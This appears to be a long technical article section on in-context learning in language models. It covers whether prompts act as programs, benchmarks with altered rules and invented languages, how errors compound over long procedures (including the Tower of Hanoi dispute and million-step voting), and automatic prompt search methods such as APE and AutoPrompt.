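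Suppose that sums in base 10 are 99 times as common in the training text as sums in base 9. In base 9 the digits stop at 8, so 5 + 4 = 10. Suppose this equation is 90 times as likely to appear in a base-9 text as in a base-10 text, where it would be a mistake. One such example in the prompt cuts the odds in favour of base 10 from 99 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1. A second shifts the odds to about 82 to 1 in favour of base 9. A few examples can therefore make a rare concept the most probable one, but no number of examples can do this for a concept whose initial probability is zero.

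Xie and colleagues assumed that the prompt's concept had been in the training data. Under this and several other conditions, they proved that predictions approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows. They also trained small models on artificial text generated from five concepts. These models learned from examples in the prompt, but failed when the prompts came from five new, randomly generated concepts.

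The researchers produced all the training text themselves, so they knew it did not contain the new concepts, a certainty that is impossible with a commercial model. But a model trained on only five concepts has little to recombine. Xie and colleagues suggested that a language model might handle some unseen concepts if it had learned general operations such as copying and reordering.

Researchers dispute whether large models follow the formula. *AutoElicit* (2024), which applies language models to statistical prediction, cites evidence that they break a rule of Bayesian inference. If the order of the examples carries no information, averaging over possible next examples should leave the current prediction unchanged, but the models' predictions changed. Bayesian behaviour is also compatible with some kinds of novelty. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes transformers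 that imitated a Bayesian predictor and still generalised to classes of mathematical functions that were not in their training data.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Experiments with random labels show that a model can perform a task without correct examples, but not that it ignores correct examples when they contain something new. Pan, Gao and colleagues separated task recognition from task learning in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023). To measure recognition, they used random labels, as Min and colleagues had done. To measure learning, they removed all description of the task and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, so that "positive" might become 1 in one prompt and 0 in the next. The model could learn which symbol to write only from the example pairs in the prompt.

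They tested three families of models, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, on 16 sets of classification questions. Scores with arbitrary symbols rose with model size and with the number of examples in the prompt, while scores with random labels stayed roughly flat. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and an OPT model with 66 billion weights did as well with arbitrary symbols as with the normal labels. Most of the experiments by Min and colleagues used models with 13 billion weights or fewer, which helps explain why labels seemed to matter so little.

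The pairings in these prompts were new, so the larger models did learn something from the text, but only which symbol stood for which kind of review. They could already tell a favourable review from an unfavourable one. They also made less progress on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Pan and colleagues acknowledged that matching the prompt's patterns to concepts from training might count as an advanced form of recognition. Recognising a known task and learning a new one may also interfere with each other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the two abilities compete during training, and that in-context learning is worse where the competition is stronger.

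### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Changing one rule of a well-known task comes closer to testing a procedure. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this for 11 tasks, including addition. Addition in base 9, for example, uses the method children learn, except that a column carries at nine instead of ten. For 27 + 62, the right-hand column adds up to nine, which base 9 writes as 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The next column, 2 + 6 + 1, is also nine, so it gives another 0 and carries 1. The answer is 100, whereas in base 10 it is 89.

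GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly in 98.2% of cases in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9, even with the instruction to think step by step. It wasn't simply overlooking the change of base, because it named the next number in base 9 correctly 90% of the time. Worked examples helped a great deal:

| Worked examples in the prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
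| 0 | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| 1 | 97.3% | 48.1% | 99.7% | 25.7% | 49.1% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 79.7% | 99.9% | 68.4% | 70.6% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

Wu and colleagues pointed out that the gains were levelling off by 16 examples, and doubted that more examples would close the gap. In base 8, the gap had already closed. Programmers use bases 8 and 16 far more than bases 9 and 11. Without examples, all four models in the study did better in bases 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11, even though base 9 is closer to base 10 than base 16 is.

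Other altered tasks showed similar drops. GPT-4 worked out the result of 73.5% of short Python programs, but only 24.8% when the prompt described an invented language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. It placed objects correctly on a map 98% of the time when north was at the top, but only 9% of the time when the map was upside down.

These results are hard to interpret. Numbers have slightly more digits on average in base 9 than in base 10, so the sums may be a little harder. Base 9 also certainly appears in some training text, and Wu and colleagues did not claim otherwise. A defender of the Bayesian account could therefore argue that each example makes a rare concept more probable. Someone who thinks the model learns a new procedure could reply that a model that had only memorised base-10 sums would have scored close to zero in other bases. Wu and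 colleagues treated reasoning and reciting as the ends of a continuum.

The basic prompts also named the altered rule without spelling out the method, so they tested whether GPT-4 could adapt its own routine rather than whether it could follow a complete set of written steps. When Zhou and colleagues put errors into every step of their worked sums, the model followed the text so closely that its accuracy collapsed.

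### Rare ciphers

A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "Stay here!" into "Fgnl urer!". The decoding method is the same for every shift. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) told GPT-4 which shift to use, showed it an example and asked it to decode ordinary English sentences. It got 82% right with a shift of 1, 2% with a shift of 2 and 76% with a shift of 3.

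GPT-4 reached 50% accuracy only on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are also the most common shifts in a large sample of web text. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. On rarer shifts, GPT-4 tended to produce fluent sentences with little connection to the message. With a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

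McCoy and colleagues also invented Boar Etruscan, a variant of Pig Latin that adds "-uv" to each word instead of "-ay". GPT-4 put 39% of sentences into Pig Latin correctly and 13% into Boar Etruscan. The variant is no harder, so the difference suggests that the model relied heavily on having seen Pig Latin in training. But nobody had used Boar Etruscan before, so the 13% suggests that the model could sometimes combine the familiar steps with a new ending.

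Later results changed this picture considerably. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that GPT-4 averaged 32% across all the shifts when prompted to write out its steps. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it the same kinds of task and found it did about as well on rare variants as on common ones. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%.

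The earlier pattern reappeared on harder tasks. When every word in a list began with the same letter, o1 sorted the list better into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% when the correct answer was an improbable string of words to 92% when it was a likely sentence. It also wrote far more tokens for ciphers with a shift of 12 than for those with a shift of 13.

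The reasoning model had evidently become much better at applying a general method, so GPT-4's failures on rare shifts were not evidence of a permanent limit. But at least in 2024, a model's answer still partly reflected which sentences were likely, even though the meaning of the hidden message should make no difference to a program that shifts letters. More explicit prompts can help. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which presents a method for automatically generating instructions, reports its largest gains on the less common shifts, possibly because the instructions explain what to do when a shift goes past the end of the alphabet.

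### Codes for a task inside the network

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a prompt has selected a stored routine, so in 2023 two groups looked for a representation of the task in the network's activations. Hendel, Geva and Globerson gave models a few examples of a simple task, such as matching countries with their capitals. They copied the list of numbers that one middle layer computed at the end of the prompt and inserted it while the model processed a new country without any examples. They called this list a task vector. The model still named the capital, and across a range of such tasks it kept most of the accuracy it had with examples. Todd and colleagues traced similar representations, which they called function vectors, to a small number of attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text. Adding a function vector to the activations could trigger the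 task even within ordinary prose.

We would expect a compact code like this if the model uses examples to locate a task it already knows. The code for "capital of" does not contain the capitals, which the model must already have in its weights. Todd and colleagues could sometimes add and subtract vectors to get the code for a combined task, so a code need not correspond to one indivisible routine.

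These experiments mainly used tasks that take one word or short phrase and return another. In an algorithm such as bubble sort, the right action changes from step to step, so one fixed code cannot represent the whole procedure. The network might form a new code at each step, perhaps one for comparing and another for swapping, but task vectors do not explain how it would use the rules in the prompt to choose between them.

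### What a prefix cannot change

In 2023, Petrov, Torr and Bibi studied what a fixed network cannot do, whatever prefix comes before its input. A prefix can be ordinary words or lists of numbers trained for the purpose. In a single attention layer, each position divides its attention among the others. If one position gives 60% of its attention to one word and 30% to another, adding a prefix that receives half of that position's attention reduces the shares to 30% and 15%, but the first word still gets twice as much as the second.

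Let t be the layer's output at that position without the prefix, α the share of attention that goes to the prefix, and v what the prefix contributes. The new output is

t′ = (1 − α)t + αv

A prefix can weaken an attention layer's original output and add something to it, but it cannot change how the layer compares the input's words with each other. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the weights that determine attention. In one experiment, Petrov and colleagues trained a small network to sort lists in ascending order, and no prefix they found through training could make it sort them in descending order. They concluded that prefixes are good at bringing out or combining skills a model already has, but may fail on a new task that needs a new pattern of attention.

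This restriction is weaker in a deep network. The first layer mixes information from the prefix into the representation of every word, so later layers can distribute their attention differently. In 2024, the same three researchers proved that, with suitable weights, even one attention head can approximate any continuous function on a sphere as closely as desired, given a long enough prefix. They also proved a similar result for functions on whole sequences, but it requires a deeper network.

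The two results are compatible. The earlier one limits what a prefix can do to a network with fixed weights, while the later one shows that some weights make the network fully programmable. The transformer that Qiu and colleagues designed as an interpreter is an extreme case, since its attention patterns already include everything needed to read and carry out instructions. Experiments are needed to determine how close a trained language model comes to this.

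### Invented languages and rule systems

Something is most certain to be new to a model if it did not exist when the model was trained. *KoAGE* (2026) therefore tests language models on recently coined Korean words. Proprietary models could define 11.1% of the words that appeared after their training data ended, presumably by guessing from the parts of the word. Adding a single sentence that used the word raised this by about 20 percentage points. The models learned from the text, but they still could not define most of the new words, and a word's meaning is much simpler than a procedure.

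*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes tests with invented grammatical rules that are rare or unknown in human languages, such as unusual word orders. The tests leave out tasks that nobody learns from exposure to language alone, such as counting, on the grounds that a model is unlikely to have learned them either. A model passes if its answers shift systematically in the direction the rule predicts, even if many of them are wrong. That standard is reasonable for showing that the model has represented a new rule at all, but it is too lenient for showing that a prompt works as a program, because a program has to apply its rules correctly nearly every time.

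Programming languages allow a stricter test, because a computer can run the result. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave models 80 problems to solve in five deliberately awkward languages. One of them, Whitespace, ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks. The prompt included the language's full documentation. The best of the five models solved all 80 problems in Python or JavaScript. The highest score in any of the awkward languages was 11.2%, or nine problems, which GPT-5.4 reached in Befunge-98 with up to five chances to correct its program using feedback from test runs. Adding three solved examples to the documentation raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

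Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap to unfamiliarity, but their results only partly support this. On the code-sharing site GitHub, they counted 684,596 projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 86 as Befunge-98. The best score in Befunge was nevertheless almost twice that in Brainfuck, so rarity alone does not determine difficulty. Even experienced programmers find these languages hard. The documentation also explains what each command does but not how to solve the problem, so the model has to invent a procedure as well as follow unfamiliar rules. In an earlier study they cite, examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a language based on Python. A prompt seems to help more when its rules resemble something the model knows.

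A model may also know more about a rare language than people assume. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests models on FORM, a language for manipulating very long algebraic formulas. Without documentation, none of the models wrote a valid program on two of the three test sets. On the third, which had more general problems and more lenient marking, GLM-5.3 completed 46.9% of the tasks.

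*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) is the broadest of these tests. Specialists wrote 500 long prompts containing information that models were unlikely to have seen. Some of it was fictional, such as the legal system of an imaginary country, some was altered from real material, and some came from obscure or very recent sources. The tasks include playing new games by their rules, writing code in invented languages and carrying out unfamiliar operating procedures. When the researchers removed this material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, which is good evidence that the answers depended on the prompt. With the material, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

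The models could do almost nothing without the material, so even these scores show that they can use new rules from a prompt. The scores also show that models of late 2025, since replaced by stronger ones, did this unreliably. But the marking is demanding. Each task has 16.6 requirements on average, and a model that met each one 92% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all of them in only about a quarter of tasks.

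Dou and colleagues found that many failures came from ignoring what the prompt contained. A July 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, supports this finding. It traces 95.5% of the specification items it examined to the task or its accompanying material, mostly to explicit statements, so the models had usually received the information they needed. Twelve existing methods for making better use of a long prompt produced only limited gains.

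Llama 4 applied a long list of arbitrary rules without error when a program outside the model chose which symbols to show it. In CL-bench, by contrast, the model has to work out for itself which of the rules in thousands of words of text apply, and then combine them. Models given a new procedure therefore seem to have less trouble accepting an unfamiliar rule than finding the right one when it is needed, particularly when a more familiar rule would also fit.

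## How many steps a model can carry out before it errs

A processor can run a loop a million times without a mistake. A language model that applies the right rule 99 times out of 100 does well on most tests, but in a procedure with hundreds of steps it has hundreds of chances to make a mistake, and one mistake can make every later result wrong.

### How errors compound

Suppose a model has a step accuracy of p, meaning that it carries out any single step correctly with probability p. If the steps are independent, it gets through t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. Its horizon length is the number of steps at which this probability falls to a chosen level s:

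H = ln(s) / ln(p)

When s is one half, a model with 99% step accuracy has a horizon of about 69 steps. The horizon is 693 steps at 99.9% and about 6,900 at 99.99%. When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this arithmetic. In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun made a similar calculation in a talk that included a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) stressed that gains that look small on a test of single steps can greatly lengthen the horizon. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9%, for example, makes the horizon ten times as long.

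The formula relies on two assumptions that do not hold for real models: that step accuracy stays the same throughout a run, regardless of what happened in earlier steps, and that a model never corrects a mistake.

### A running total

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they cannot work out what to do or because they cannot keep doing it, so they supplied both the plan and the facts. Their prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the experimenter names one or more of these words, and the model must look up their values and add them to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57. If "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) come next, the total falls to −39.

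In the first experiment, each turn named one word and the models had to reply with only the total. Sinha and colleagues tested two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with 4 to 32 billion weights. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A constant step accuracy of about 95% would give that result, but the model was more accurate than that on the first turn, so it must have got worse during the run. When the researchers asked only for the value of a word, or only for the sum of two numbers, accuracy stayed nearly perfect over long runs, so neither operation by itself explains the errors.

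As a run goes on, the text gets longer and contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the effects of length and mistakes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones with a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted an update as correct if it added the right value to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake did not count again.

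Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone does some harm. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a study that found such harm even when the extra text was only whitespace. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion weights handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

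A likely cause is that a history full of wrong totals acts as a few-shot prompt for more wrong totals. The effect may also matter in practice. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs by software agents and judged that something similar had happened in 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, though they admit these judgements are subjective.

Letting the model think before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3. Its accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made the model less likely to continue a pattern, or deleting its reasoning from previous turns may have helped. An ordinary chain-of-thought prompt did not remove the effect in Gemma 3. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context did help models that answered without thinking. No necessary information was lost in this task, because the last total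 is the only part of the history that the next step needs.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single reply while getting the final total right at least 80% of the time. The results date from September 2025. The last column gives the error rate each score would imply if errors were independent, calculated by reversing the compounding formula.

| Model | Steps in one reply | Implied rate of error |
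|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

By the same formula, the horizons at 50% accuracy would be about three times as long. When DeepSeek-V3 and other large models had to answer without a chain of thought, none got beyond six steps.

Sums are easier for a model than most programs because the order of the numbers doesn't matter, so the model can add them in groups and check the subtotals. The researchers therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, where order does matter, and again found that models could do almost nothing without a chain of thought and much more with one. They ran each commercial model only 20 to 50 times, and newer models have since replaced them all.

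### Long arithmetic procedures

Panda and colleagues found that 15 models did much worse on long arithmetic procedures than on short ones. The prompt included every line of each procedure. In a typical one, S1 and S2 are two given numbers, S3 = S1 + S2, S4 = S3 − S2, and so on, and the model has to give the last value.

The average scores do not fit the compounding formula. A score of 63% on five steps implies a step accuracy of about 91%, and at that rate only one run in 6,500 would get through 95 steps without an error, but one in five did. The average mixes very different models. Two with 7 billion weights were almost always wrong even on short procedures, while gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, got 60% right over the whole benchmark. Many of the failures on short procedures must have had causes other than an occasional wrong step.

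For the ten models that usually showed their working, Panda and colleagues also checked each line against the model's own earlier values. The share of the procedure completed before the first mistake fell from 89% for five-step procedures to 28% for 95-step ones. Arithmetic slips were the most common first mistake. But bookkeeping errors, such as using the wrong earlier value or skipping a line, rose from 22.5% to 36.3% of first mistakes, so the models found it harder to keep track of the procedure as well as to calculate. Some arithmetic slips were only rounding differences. When the researchers allowed a difference of 1% instead of 0.1%, one model's average share of correct steps before the first mistake rose from 52% to 85%.

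The prompt caused some of the failures because it asked for all intermediate steps but also for an output containing only the final answer between two tags. The gpt-oss model often answered at once and showed its steps in only 15.5% of outputs. Replies with no readable answer made up 28.8% of the failures at five steps and 43.1% at 95 steps. A model that stops before giving an answer has failed to run the program, but that is different from doing a step wrong.

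The scoring was also strict, since answers had to match to three decimal places even though some procedures consist entirely of multiplications, with results as large as 10¹⁹⁰. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 56.6% on the whole benchmark. It did much better on two easier sets with inputs between 0 and 1, one using only addition and the other a mix of operations. There it got 96.8% of the answers right over the full range of lengths, and every step was correct in 99.3% of its runs. Panda and colleagues tested no commercial frontier models, so the fall to 20% applies mainly to small and medium-sized open models given an awkward prompt.

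### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about long procedures began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published a study that tested reasoning models on puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

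Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle but failed almost completely from about eight or nine disks. As the puzzles approached this size, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limits.

Shojaee and colleagues then added pseudocode for the standard method to the prompt. The method moves n disks from the first peg to the third by moving the top n − 1 to the second peg, moving the largest disk to the third, and then moving the other n − 1 on top of it. It moves each stack of n − 1 disks in the same way. The researchers expected the pseudocode to help, since carrying out a method should take much less work than finding one. But the models failed at about the same number of disks as before, and the researchers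 concluded that reasoning models have trouble following logical steps as well as devising them.

A sudden failure is less mysterious than it looks. Even a model with an unchanging step accuracy of 99% would seem to collapse over a few disks:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a faultless run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

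But the measured drop was steeper than compounding alone can explain. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks. If it solved 95% of those puzzles, constant accuracy per step would mean solving about 66% with eight disks. The models' accuracy per step must have been lower on the larger puzzles, as it fell during the running totals.

Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for at most 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen conceded that the models failed well before that, but argued that they were cutting their answers short by choice. He quoted one reply in which the model stopped to keep its answer from getting too long. He also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote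 a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten it came within about the first 100 of 1,023. Lack of space does not explain errors this early. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) put the full answer for eight disks at only about 3,060 tokens, not counting the model's reasoning.

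Other critics had suggested that long answers fail because each token is drawn at random, so the model eventually draws a bad one. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by running DeepSeek-R1 with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. It solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% with random sampling. Random sampling therefore did not cause the failures. This does not refute the compounding argument, because a model can also give the highest probability to a wrong move.

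An independent group, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), then tried to remove the limit on output. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without end. The group concluded that output limits only partly explained the failures.

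The critics were right about another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross a river without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, but the original study had counted the models' failures on these cases against them. On solvable versions, Gemini succeeded even with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases, but pointed out that their models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

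Supplying the algorithm made no difference, which is evidence against the program view, but weaker evidence than it seems. Lawsen's test suggests that these models, or closely related ones, had already learned the method, so the prompt added little. The method is also awkward to carry out as text, because the model has to keep track of which of many nested transfers it is in the middle of. The required answer listed only the moves, not the position after each one, so the model had to reconstruct the pegs from the list. The best bubble-sort prompts, by contrast, had the model write out its complete state at every step.

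Shojaee and colleagues also supplied an algorithm for Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces, and again saw no gain. But that algorithm was only to try every legal move and go back when stuck. The model still had to do the whole search, so the experiment hardly tests whether a model can follow prescribed steps.

### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025, researchers at the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason before it answers. Their system, MAKER, makes a separate request for every move (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*).

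Each request contains the rules, a strategy that works for any even number of disks, the current position and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, and a conventional program puts both into the next request. Each request omits the rest of the run, so the model's earlier mistakes cannot affect it and its accuracy per step does not fall as the puzzle gets longer. The strategy needs only the current position and the previous move, so the model also doesn't have to keep track of nested transfers.

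A model that is right 99.9% of the time would still have no chance of getting through a million moves, so MAKER takes a vote on each one. It keeps asking the same question until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, and a single wrong answer competes with it, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The probability of a faultless run is the probability that voting picks the right move, raised to the power of the number of moves. If each vote has a 99.9% chance of being correct, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a run a thousand times longer would need a few more votes per move. But the cost rises exponentially with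 the number of moves in each request, because long answers rarely match exactly.

Voting works only if the model is right more than half the time and different attempts do not share the same mistake. Both conditions held for most moves. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 positions, the model never got the same position wrong in both. But a few positions were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced shared errors by discarding any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Replies beyond about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

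Sinha and colleagues found that voting barely helped models keep running totals. One likely reason is that the models voted with the whole history in view, so earlier mistakes could skew every vote at once. But a model given only the current position cannot detect that an earlier step went wrong, so an error that gets past the vote is permanent. *LEAD* (2026) tries to overcome this drawback on the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping.

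The million-move run shows that text can direct a model accurately at every step. But the surrounding software kept the state, divided up the work and decided which answers to accept, so the run does not show that a model can carry out a long program on its own. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code could also have solved the puzzle.

### Keeping track for 196 steps

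A test from September 2026 leaves much more of this work to the model. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns a message into a 128-bit code by scrambling four 32-bit numbers in 64 rounds. The model got short instructions and seven conventional tools that did the arithmetic. It had to make 196 tool calls in the right order, pass the right numbers to each, and rearrange the four numbers itself after every round. One wrong digit makes the final code wrong, and nobody can guess the code without doing the steps.

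With one of the two companies that hosted the model, 34 runs ended with a code, and 21 of the codes were correct. This 62% success rate would correspond to a step accuracy of about 99.75%. But another 71 runs ended without a code. Some of these were development runs that the researchers had aborted, but if all 71 count as failures, the success rate drops to 20%.

In the MD5 task, the model succeeded only if the software kept its earlier reasoning in the context. Without it, the model usually went into a loop or stopped early. Qwen3 did well on the running totals without its old reasoning because each visible answer contained the whole state, whereas in the MD5 task the model did its rearranging in its reasoning. Lost information cannot be the only cause of the failures, because moving exactly the same text into the visible reply did not help. The model still usually failed within the first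 24 steps, perhaps because its training had taught it to look for its reasoning in a particular place.

Pai and Xian compared the failed runs with the correct sequence and found that the most common new mistake was rearranging the four numbers wrongly. In seven of the long runs, the model also jumped from round 39 straight to round 48. Random slips would not keep happening at the same place, so this mistake probably comes from how the model keeps count. In another version, copies of the model did the arithmetic instead of tools, with three votes on each operation. Most failures still came from the copy that kept track of the run, even when the researchers corrected all the arithmetic.

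The gpt-oss model dates from 2025, and the evidence on long procedures is less direct for newer models. *ExeWorldBench* (October 2026) tests models on writing code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event has to cause the next. With 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of what it scored on short sequences, and Fable 5.1 had a similar drop when it worked through Anthropic's coding tool. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it worked through OpenAI's coding tool. The models have to devise the chain of events themselves, so the benchmark does not measure how long they can follow steps given to them. GPT-5's successors may be able to carry out more than its 2,176 additions.

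### Is it the machine or the program?

Someone who thinks of a prompt as a program can blame all these failures on an unreliable machine. An adding machine with a worn gear still runs an addition procedure, even if it seldom gets to the end of a long column. Conventional computers also need error correction, because bits occasionally flip in memory and in transmission. On this view, what matters is whether the model does what the text says up to its first mistake, and in MAKER it nearly always did. The proofs of universality avoid the problem by giving the machine exact arithmetic.

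This defence works well for isolated slips but less well for self-conditioning. A processor that computes a wrong total carries it forward but is no more likely to get the next addition wrong. When a language model without a reasoning step writes a wrong total, that total joins the text that determines its later behaviour, in effect becoming part of the program, and makes further mistakes more likely. Reasoning has largely removed this problem in at least one family of models, and software that clears out old text can do the same, but someone who writes a long procedure in a prompt cannot assume that its instructions will be followed as reliably at step 500 as at step 5.

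Stopping early and skipping the same eight rounds are also not purely random errors. In both cases the model abandons the procedure instead of carrying out a step badly, so voting on individual steps cannot correct the error unless other software keeps count.

The Tower of Hanoi experiment also does not show whether the models used the algorithm in their prompts, since they could have produced the same moves from memory. A better test would supply a correct but unusual method, such as one that takes a longer route, and check whether the moves before the first mistake follow that route or the familiar one.

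## Prompts found by automatic search

Jojic and colleagues found their bubble-sort prompts by trial and error, and a computer can do the same. In a prompt search, a program tests many prompts on a fixed model, using questions with known answers, and keeps the ones that score best, called optimized prompts.

An automatic search that raises the score has found text that improves the model's performance on the task. Because the search selects prompts only by score, the prompt it finds may specify a procedure, pick out a procedure the model already has, or work for reasons no reader can see.

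### The search problem

Let M be a language model with fixed weights, p a prompt, and (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ) a sample of questions with their right answers. The function s scores each of the model's answers, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The search looks for

p* = argmax_p (1/n) Σᵢ s(M(p, xᵢ), yᵢ)

which is the prompt with the highest average score on the sample. Users want a high average on future questions, so researchers test the winning prompt on questions that the search never used.

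A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts, which is too many to try, so search methods differ mainly in how they choose which ones to test.

In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) called this problem natural language program synthesis. In ordinary program synthesis, a computer searches for a program that meets a specification, often a list of inputs with the desired outputs. Given pairs such as "cat → a", it might find a function that returns the second letter of a word. The researchers' method, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), searches for an English instruction that does the same job.

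A conventional synthesizer works in a language with fixed rules, so it can reject many candidates without running them and can sometimes prove that a program is correct. In prompt search, the only way to find out what a candidate does is to run it. For the second-letter task, APE found an instruction that any reader would accept as correct, but the model gave the right answer for only 87% of the test words.

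### Swapping tokens with gradients

Some of the first searches used the model's own internal calculations to decide which tokens to try. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, applied this idea to BERT and RoBERTa, two small models that fill in blanks in a text instead of continuing it. To classify a film review, they gave the model the review, then a few extra tokens, then a blank. Some words in the blank counted as "positive" and others as "negative". The extra tokens were the same for every review, and the search had to find them:

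1. Fill the open positions with placeholder tokens.
2. Pick one position and compute the gradient there, which shows how quickly the log-probability of the right label would rise if each of the numbers representing the token increased slightly.
3. Use the gradient to estimate the effect of putting every other token in the vocabulary in that position, and make a shortlist of the best ones, for example 10 or 100.
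4. Run the model with each token on the shortlist and keep the one that makes the right labels most probable.
5. Repeat for other positions, and finally return the prompt that did best on a separate set of reviews.

If e is a token's list of numbers and g is the gradient, replacing the old token with a new one changes the log-probability by about

(e_new − e_old) · g

The old token is the same in every comparison, so the search only has to rank the candidates by e_new · g. One forward and backward pass is enough to rank the whole vocabulary, whereas testing every token directly would take tens of thousands of runs. The estimate is rough because swapping a token is not a small change, so step 4 checks the shortlist by running the model.

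Before running the search, Shin and colleagues wrote a prompt by hand. It continued each review with "this movie was" and a blank for "fantastic" or "terrible". RoBERTa classified 85.2% of test reviews correctly with this prompt and 91.4% with the best one from the search, a string of apparently unrelated words. BERT improved from 63.2% to 82.3%. Fine-tuning still did better, reaching 96.7% with RoBERTa. Some of the gain may come from the words that counted as positive or negative, because the researchers chose these by hand for the handwritten prompt and by training a small classifier for the automatic one.

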